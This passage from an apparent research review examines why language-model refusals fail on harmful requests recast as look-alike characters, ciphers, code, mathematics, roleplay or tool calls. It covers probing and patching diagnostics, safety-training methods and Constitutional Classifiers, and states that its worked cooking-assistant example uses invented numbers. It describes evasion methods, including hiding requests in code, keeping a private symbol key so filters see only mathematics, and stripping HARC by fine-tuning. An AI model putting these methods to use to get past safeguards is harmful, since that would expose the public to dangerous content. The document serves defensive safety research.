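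Choosing the best layer or threshold on the test requests is a milder form of the same error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they set every threshold on the same 200 requests for which they reported results. Chowdhury and colleagues used about a quarter of their requests to choose settings for their main interventions, another quarter to check those settings, and the remaining half for the final test.

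It also helps to know whether a probe detects harm or an approaching refusal. Comparing harmful requests that a model answered with harmless ones that it refused can help distinguish the two. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) makes this comparison for a probe on the answers of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. The median score was 0.998 for harmful answers and 0.008 for refusals of harmless requests, so the probe mostly tracked harm. But a tenth of those refusals scored above 0.917, which suggests that the probe also responded somewhat to refusal.

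Length and unreadable encodings remain useful controls, but they are not sufficient on their own. For a related probe, Zhang and colleagues found that 14 of 15 encodings passed the label-shuffling test, but only two exceeded the minimum set by unreadable encodings. Length mattered little for refusals themselves, since adjusting for it changed the harm gap by at most 0.024 in any model.

### What patching proves

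A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, and patching can show whether that information affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the test establishes. Copying an activation from the plain run, which ends in refusal, into the reformulated run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore refusal. Copying from the reformulated run into the plain run tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for refusal.

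If copying an activation from the plain-text request into the reformulated one restores refusal, as in Frank's cipher test on Phi, the later steps still work, but it remains unclear whether the model detected harm in the reformulated request. To locate the failure, researchers would copy the harm signal and the refusal signal separately, one layer at a time.

A restored refusal may also be a side effect of the intervention. Kwon replaced the model's activation at the start of an attacked answer with the average activation from harmful requests, and the model refused in every case. Using the average from harmless requests had the same effect. Either replacement disrupted the answer, and the model then defaulted to refusing.

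More limited interventions did better. Kwon computed a harm direction from 200 requests and added it to the model's activations on 100 others, which restored refusal in 42% of them. A random direction of the same size restored refusal in 13%. Kwon then added the average difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was under attack. This restored refusal in 74% of unseen requests, while a random change of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 12% to 18%, so this intervention was fairly selective.

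A test of selectivity should copy each harmless request's own plain-text activation into its reformulated version, at the same place as before. The model should still answer. If it refuses, the patch is causing refusals for some reason other than harm. Copying an activation from a harmful request into a harmless one is a worse test, because the copied activation in effect marks the request as harmful, so a refusal would be expected.

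Many repairs also make models refuse harmless requests. One intervention by Chowdhury and colleagues reduced harmful answers in all four models tested, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, moving one type of weight from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training restored many refusals, but in one of the two model families it also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

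A patch that fails is harder to interpret than one that works. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes Codestral-Mamba, a programming model in which a probe separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Strengthening the refusal direction never made the model refuse, and at high strengths its text broke down instead. The paper attributes this to the model having had little safety training and rarely refusing anything. Researchers must therefore check that a model refuses the plain versions of the requests before they draw conclusions from a failed patch. Frank's failed patch in Qwen has this problem.

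A mechanistic diagnostic would also need to check the models' answers, because a model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in ordinary chat and again with access to functions such as placing a trade or changing a grade. Under normal prompting, 10% to 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe function call. A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe calls in every model, with scores from 0.76 to 0.86.

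Gupta and colleagues then patched the refusal signal back to its level in chat. This reversed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma. In most of the reversed cases the model made no call, and 80% to 96% of the calls the patched models still made were unsafe. The signal predicted failures best in Llama (0.86), where patching had the smallest effect (13%), so a signal can predict a failure very well and explain little of it. The experiment also changed the wording of the requests when it added the tools, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated without a template control.

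### A worked example with invented numbers

The school's cooking assistant can illustrate how these tests determine whether a model fails to recognize nuts in a logic problem or recognizes them but doesn't refuse. The numbers that follow are invented.

The researchers write 400 pairs of requests. In one pair, the first request is for a cake with walnuts and no butter, and the second is for a cake with butter and no walnuts. Both requests use the same words and have the same length, so a probe can't use either feature to tell them apart. The researchers use 200 pairs to fit the probe and choose the layers, and keep the other 200 for testing. They write every request in plain text, in plain text with the puzzle's instructions, and as a logic problem.

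| Invented results for the 200 test pairs | Plain | Template control | Logic problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines recipes with nuts | 94% | 90% | 22% |
| Declines recipes without nuts | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Names the missing ingredient, recipes with nuts | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Names the missing ingredient, recipes without nuts | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Probe score for nuts (0.5 is guessing) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
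| Refusal signal for recipes with nuts (plain text = 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The gap between the two refusal rates is 0.90 in plain text, 0.84 when the instructions are added, and 0.17 when the requests are also rewritten as a logic problem. The instructions therefore account for 0.06 of the drop and the rewriting for 0.67.

In more than nine in ten of the logic problems, the assistant can name the missing ingredient, so poor comprehension can't explain most of the failures. The refusal signal is low, which counts against the idea that the task outweighed a refusal already under way. The probe reaches its full score by layer 12, before the refusal signal starts to rise in plain text at layer 15, so timing doesn't explain the failure either. On a scrambled version that the assistant can't read, the probe scores 0.51.

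The probe score favors recognition but doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the probe might be detecting information that the assistant never uses. To test this, the researchers remove the nut signal from the plain-text runs. Refusals of nut recipes drop from 94% to 31%, so the assistant does normally rely on that signal. The researchers then patch the logic problems.

| Invented tests on the logic problems | Result | Expected if the assistant had missed the nuts |
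|---|---|---|
| Declines nut recipes, no patch | 22% | 22% |
| After copying in the plain-text nut signal | 26% | About 80% |
| After copying in the plain-text refusal signal | 81% | About 80% |
| After a random change of the same size | 23% | About 22% |
| Declines nut-free recipes after copying in their own plain-text refusal signal | 6% | About 5% |

Copying in the refusal signal works under either explanation, so the rise to 81% doesn't distinguish between them. Restoring the nut signal does, and it hardly changes anything because the signal was already there. If the assistant had missed the nuts, the probe would have scored close to 0.5 on the logic problems, and restoring the signal would have brought back most refusals.

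Finally, people read the patched answers and confirm that they are refusals to give a nut recipe, not garbled text or failed attempts at the puzzle. The researchers can then conclude that the assistant recognized the nuts but that this didn't lead it to refuse. This conclusion applies to one assistant and one kind of logic problem, so the researchers would need to repeat the work on other models and on another form, such as a coding task, before treating it as a general fact about reformulated requests.

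### How the existing studies compare

No study of code or mathematics comes close to meeting all these requirements. The table grades five of the most relevant studies. Two of them, like Kwon's, leave the request in ordinary English, so comprehension is not in doubt.

| Study | Change of form | Matched harmless requests | Comprehension | Unseen requests for testing | Causal test on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
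| Zhang and colleagues | Look-alike characters | Yes, in all three versions | Measured on both sets | Yes, after the correction | None |
| Frank | Cipher | In plain text | Left open | For the plain-text probes | Yes, with success in one of two models |
| Chua and colleagues | Coding task | No | Not reported | Yes, for the directions | None on the coding task's activations |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Roleplay | Yes | Not in doubt | Yes, in the main interventions | Yes, in four models |
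| Gupta and colleagues | Access to tools | Yes, but no template control | Not in doubt | Unclear | Yes, in five models |

Zhang and colleagues have the best set of requests, and adding a causal test to their design would be the most direct way to get a proper diagnosis for character changes. Frank ran a causal test but did not establish whether the models understood the cipher. For the coding task, Chua and colleagues compared harmful requests from one collection with everyday conversations from another, so their directions may partly reflect differences in subject and style.

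The roleplay study has the best design to copy, although it is also flawed. In its original comparison, the plain requests to Llama and Qwen came with a standard system message that the roleplay versions lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern without that message in either condition, and the later experiments on separate parts of the roleplay kept the message constant.

The table still doesn't cover deep rewriting. Only the companies that make the leading commercial models could run the full diagnostic on them, because outsiders can't inspect the activations.

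### Why the diagnosis matters

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that no longer recognizes harm when a request is written as code or mathematics needs more or better safety data, while a model that recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse needs the link between recognition and refusal repaired. More examples of harm may add little in the second case.

Chua and colleagues' method of tying the harm and refusal signals together shows that a remedy can have little effect when it doesn't fit the failure. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of requests reworded by a second model from 47% to 6%, but that of the coding task only from 35% to 29%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates fell from 75% to 14% and from 42% to 34%, respectively. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to the coding task's weak harm signal, because the method can only strengthen a signal that is already there.

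Their explanation is plausible, but the result for a larger model complicates it. On Llama-3.1-70B, the same method reduced the coding task's success rate from 69% to 24%. Perhaps the larger model detected more of the harm in code. Measuring the harm signal in both models before training, with matched harmless coding tasks as controls, would test this.

The other explanations call for different remedies. If the model recognizes a harmful request too late, checking its answer as it writes could catch what it missed while reading. If its tendency to complete the task outweighs its tendency to refuse, developers would need training examples in which the two conflict, and those examples could be in plain English. If the model doesn't understand the code or mathematics in which a request is written, it may need no remedy yet, but its developer should retest it whenever its coding or mathematics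 improves.

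## Whether broader training, reasoning or separate filters close the gap

When a model answers harmful requests written in a new form, its developer can add examples of refusing such requests to the safety training data. This should help with that form, but it will help with forms the developer hasn't thought of only if the model learns something more general. Researchers disagree about whether it will. Others think the disagreement matters less if developers add a separate filter, which can block harmful answers that the model should have refused to give.

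### Tülu 3 after each phase of training

Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from the end of each training phase, all built on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues sent each version the same harmful and harmless requests, in plain text and in look-alike characters. The shortfall in the table is the harm gap in plain text minus the harm gap in look-alike characters.

| | After example answers | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
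|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: refuses harmful | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: refuses harmless | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alike: refuses harmful | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Look-alike: refuses harmless | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Look-alike: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Between the model's first and last versions, the harm gap rose by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 in look-alike characters. The whole improvement carried over to the unusual form, but in absolute terms the model ended about as far behind there as it began. The look-alike gap grew from 36% to 58% of the plain-text gap, so by that measure the model caught up somewhat.

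A stronger objection to the pessimist's reading is that the shortfall left after training was mostly over-refusal, whereas the worry about code and mathematics is that models will answer harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests account for 0.32 of the final shortfall of 0.34. At the end of training, the model refused 94% of harmful requests in look-alike characters, almost as many as in plain text (96%).

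Oddly, the two improvements also came at different times. Nearly all of the plain-text improvement came with preference training, but more than half of the look-alike improvement came in the last phase, which has no obvious connection to harm. Perhaps the model got better at handling awkward input. The difference in timing may also be partly chance, since Zhang and colleagues tested only the change from first version to last for significance (a rise of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.38).

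Two other character encodings showed gains of 0.30 and 0.36, but four of the six measurements behind those figures failed a check for answers that just repeated the request. None of the encodings was code or mathematics, and all the results come from one recipe for a model with 8 billion parameters. We also can't tell whether the results reflect generalization or practice unless we know whether the recipe's safety examples included altered text.

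### Adding code and mathematics to the safety data

The published research seems to lack a decisive experiment, which would train copies of one model on safety data that differed only in the forms covered, then test every copy on a form none had seen. One copy might be trained on refusals in prose, and another on the same refusals plus harmful and harmless coding tasks. If the second copy refused more harmful requests written in set theory than the first, without refusing more harmless ones, training on code would have improved safety beyond code.

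Most work that adds code to safety data addresses requests for harmful software rather than harmful requests written as code. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) states that existing safety datasets are not tailored to code generation. Its researchers found 744 requests for malicious code in PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset, and used a language model to expand them to 2,000. A model trained on these requests learns more about refusing to write malware than about refusing requests that arrive as code.

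The closest thing to a test on a form left out of training comes from Chua and colleagues, who introduced HARC, the method that ties the harm and refusal signals together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in several ways, then attacked each version with three prose jailbreaks and the coding task from 2024. They used the same published set of harmful requests with refusals, along with ordinary conversations, for both ordinary refusal training and HARC. They describe no coding tasks among the harmful examples. The table gives the average success rate of the three prose jailbreaks, the success rate of the coding task, and the share of requests refused on XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

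| Training | Llama: prose | Llama: code | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: prose | Qwen: code | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.7% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 70.4% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 5.8% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 17.4% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Preference pairs | 3.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% | 30.0% | 39.7% | 16.5% |
| RepBend | 0.5% | 29.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| HARC | 2.7% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |
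| HARC and preference pairs | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Training on refusal examples worked very well against jailbreaks in prose but made both models more vulnerable to the coding task. This is the best evidence that broader training doesn't close the gap. The models' new refusals extended to other kinds of disguised prose but not to code, even though the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. But each result comes from a single training run, and the comparison doesn't show why the coding task succeeded more often after training.

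Preference training on Llama is a partial counterexample, because it cut the coding task's success rate by more than half. But the model also refused almost half of the harmless requests on XSTest, so some of that protection may have been indiscriminate. Drawing the preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains those requests for malicious code, may also have helped. On Qwen, the same training barely affected the coding task. RepBend, which reshapes a model's activations, nearly eliminated the coding task's success on Qwen by producing a model that refused every harmless request in the test.

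### How HARC works

HARC adds a small set of trainable weights to an existing model and adjusts them with a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the model's activation at the last token of a request. Let p_ref be the same measure for the refusal direction, taken at the formatting tokens that follow the request. For a harmful request, the loss is

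L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level that both signals should reach. For a harmless request, both signals should be at or below zero:

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful request hidden behind a persona has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.4, so training pushes only the refusal signal higher. If both signals are at least 0.5, the loss is zero and training pushes neither.

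The same loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of an answer, using directions computed from answers. Chua and colleagues included this part because some attacks hide the harm while the model reads but not while it writes. The full loss is a weighted sum:

L_total = a·L_reading + b·L_answering + c·L_preserve + d·L_refusal

L_preserve, which has the largest weight, penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. L_refusal is the ordinary training loss on the text of a refusal. The directions shift as the model changes, so the researchers recompute them every 200 steps and blend the new ones with the old.

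HARC reduced the average success rate across all four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen, a factor of about 4.7 for each. On the coding task alone, the factor was only about 1.2. HARC also reduced over-refusal on XSTest, a major advantage over the other methods.

Chua and colleagues attribute the small improvement on code to the task's weak harm signal, but this doesn't follow from the formula. When both signals are zero, the loss for a harmful request is 2m, much higher than in the persona example, and cosine similarity changes fastest near zero. A simpler explanation is that the harmful training data apparently contained no coding tasks, so the loss never applied to one. If so, adding harmful and harmless coding tasks to HARC's data could work much better on code than the published result suggests.

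When HARC was combined with preference training on Llama, the coding task's success rate fell to 6% and none of the prose attacks succeeded. On Qwen, the combination helped with code but undid much of HARC's protection in prose. So there is no reliable method yet, even for these two models. HARC is also easy to remove for anyone who has the weights, since training on about 160 harmful examples was enough. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat it.

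### Training a model to ignore form

Optimists believe that a model represents a request in much the same way whatever its form. Developers can also try to make this true through training. Deliberative alignment trains the model's written reasoning, and *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the activations behind that reasoning. One part of the method pulls together the representations of two versions of the same piece of reasoning and pushes those of other pieces away. Another rewards the model when the safety predicted from its activations agrees with a judge's assessment of its final answer.

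On two small reasoning models, the method improved the safety of the reasoning by 82.1% on average and the safety of the final answers by 89.6%, relative to the original models. The first part of the method is close to what a developer would want for code and mathematics, but it paired versions of the model's reasoning, not of the user's request, and those versions were only paraphrases or copies with tokens missing. A model could learn to ignore such differences without learning that a request written as a proof can mean the same as a plain question. Pairing each request with a mathematical version would be a more direct attempt to close the gap, and testing the model on a third form left out of training would show whether what it learned generalizes.

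The effects of successful safety training may not last. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three models on preference pairs, which reduced the average success rate of one prose jailbreak from 41.1% to 2.7%. After further training on harmless instructions, the rate rose to 43.6%. A company that trains its model to refuse harmful requests written as code, and then trains it to be a better programmer, would therefore need to test those refusals again.

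### Red-teaming in many forms

Developers can't train a model on a form of request until someone thinks of it, so the variety of attempts matters in red-teaming. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October with an automated system, judged by whether its findings were more substantial overall than those from bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers. A system could do very well on that criterion by finding many variations on a few forms.

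*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers in open-ended red-teaming got harmful requests past one of Anthropic's filters by placing them inside ordinary-looking code. Anthropic redesigned the filter in response. The testers' success shows that people with an incentive will try code without being told to, but not how many other forms they missed.

OpenAI came closer to varying form deliberately when it tested about 20 variations on each prohibited question in its exchange with Anthropic, but it was testing finished models. A developer could learn more by training on half of the forms its red team had tried and testing on the rest. No published study seems to have done this either.

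### Stopping the answer instead

If a filter reliably catches harmful answers, the public is protected even when the model fails to refuse. The chance that a harmful answer gets out is

P(model answers) × P(filter misses the answer, given that the model gave it)

Suppose a model answers half of the harmful requests that people rewrite as mathematics. If a filter catches 95% of those answers, 2.5% of the requests still get a harmful answer. But the filter's catch rate has to be measured on answers to mathematical requests. If it catches 95% of harmful answers in general but only half of these, 25% of the requests get one.

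Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented example of separate filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one filter checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and language models use it to generate training examples for the filters. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

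Cunningham and colleagues found a weakness in filtering requests and answers separately. Code could hide a request from the first filter, and the second could not interpret a disguised answer without the question. They replaced both with an "exchange" classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the request. Requests hidden in code often became recognizable once the model began to respond.

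The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so they next put a cheaper classifier in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a probe on the activations of the model being guarded, Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores as

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Red-teamers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

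| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly costs less than a fortieth as much as the second. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded models and the testers' rewards also changed between systems.

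Still, one vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of work is a very good result, and that method did not work on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Attacks that evade filters can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two methods that break up the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. A layered defense can therefore help even when an attack succeeds in evading the filters, but the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

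### What filters cost harmless users

The original classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. The latest version flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on live traffic. That figure includes any harmful requests it caught, so the rate of false alarms must be lower still. But an average over all traffic could hide a much higher rate in an uncommon form, such as advanced logic. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize testing filters for false alarms only on plain text, because this doesn't show how the filters treat harmless text in the forms that attackers use.

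Low false-alarm rates are harder to achieve in cybersecurity, where honest and malicious users ask for many of the same things. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 have what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", which means they block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider than for earlier models and accepts that the classifiers will sometimes block ordinary debugging and secure coding.

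A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake can still get an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. This makes a wide safety margin in the classifiers easier to tolerate, but the older model's own safety training then matters again for the harmful requests they catch.

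Classifiers can also be as narrow as a patch in training. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5's new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Blocking that technique was urgent because it had prompted the US government to restrict exports of the model. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

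### Filters must understand what they read

Filters can suffer from mismatched generalization too. Developers usually make a filter smaller than the model it guards to save money, and the smaller model may be unable to interpret code or mathematics that the larger one can. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Fairoze and others got past commercial filters using encodings the filters could not decode. Wei and colleagues' call for safeguards as sophisticated as the model applies to filters as well as to training.

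Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier first decides whether a text is about biology. Only if it is does a second classifier, which uses more compute, check it for harm. The first classifier might not recognize a biological question that someone has recast in abstract algebra.

Guard models can also misjudge text they understand. *When Refusal Looks Safe* reports that they learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, and that smaller models generally make this mistake more often. Suppressing a few of the internal components responsible cut these errors by about 79% without retraining.

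One solution is a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations and so uses the model's own interpretation of a request. Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Guan and colleagues compared text monitors with probes on answers from one open model. The best text monitor detected 94.8% of harmful answers, typically after 3% of the text, and raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe ones. The best probe detected 91.3% of harmful answers after 14% of the text and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. On another model, whose safety training had worn off, blocking answers that a probe flagged cut jailbreak success from 50.0% to 4.2%.

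Those attacks were in prose, and a probe can detect only what the model represents. A probe on the request alone might well miss the coding task, which barely raised Llama's harm signal until the model began to answer. That is a good reason to keep checking as the model writes. Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

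Another way to use the model's own understanding is to have it assess the safety of each conversation just after it responds, as Claude does in the system described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment improves as the model does, so a model that learns to read a new notation can also assess conversations written in it.

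But the assessment comes after the answer, so it helps a company find and stop misuse but can't prevent the first harmful reply. The score also can't include harm that both systems missed. A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were harmful, the system would flag about 78 of those and about 999 harmless ones.

A filter also protects only where it is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers were inactive during those chats. The published tests of constitutional classifiers cover only four kinds of weapon, and a harmful request about something else, such as fraud, may face a weaker filter or none. For those requests, and for open models that people run on their own computers, protection still depends a lot on what the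 model itself learned in training.

### Translating notation back into prose

In their May 2026 study of harmful requests written as mathematics, Zhang and colleagues propose a defense called Inverse Semantic Mapping. A separate model would translate symbolic input back into ordinary language, approximating the original request, and a standard safety classifier would check the translation. They have not tested the defense, and they caution that its feasibility, cost and resistance to attackers who know about it are unknown.

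Bin Safi's results give some indirect support to the idea of using a translator, since the small models usually refused more often after decoding a request themselves. Requests with only surface rewriting into mathematics would be easy to translate back because the original words are still there, but existing safeguards already handle these requests fairly well.

A deeply rewritten request can't be traced back to a single original. The abstract version of the picnic request could equally describe stocking a vending machine or choosing books for a reading group. A translator that favored the most sinister interpretation would flag a lot of homework, while one that favored the most innocent would be useless as a safeguard. The translator would also have to be about as good at mathematics as the model it protected, which adds to the cost.

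A filter on the answer has more information to work with, because an answer that gives practical instructions has to mention the real things involved. This doesn't help if the user keeps a private list of what each symbol stands for and asks only for the abstract solution. The request and the answer would then contain only mathematics, with nothing the model or the filter could use to identify the harm.
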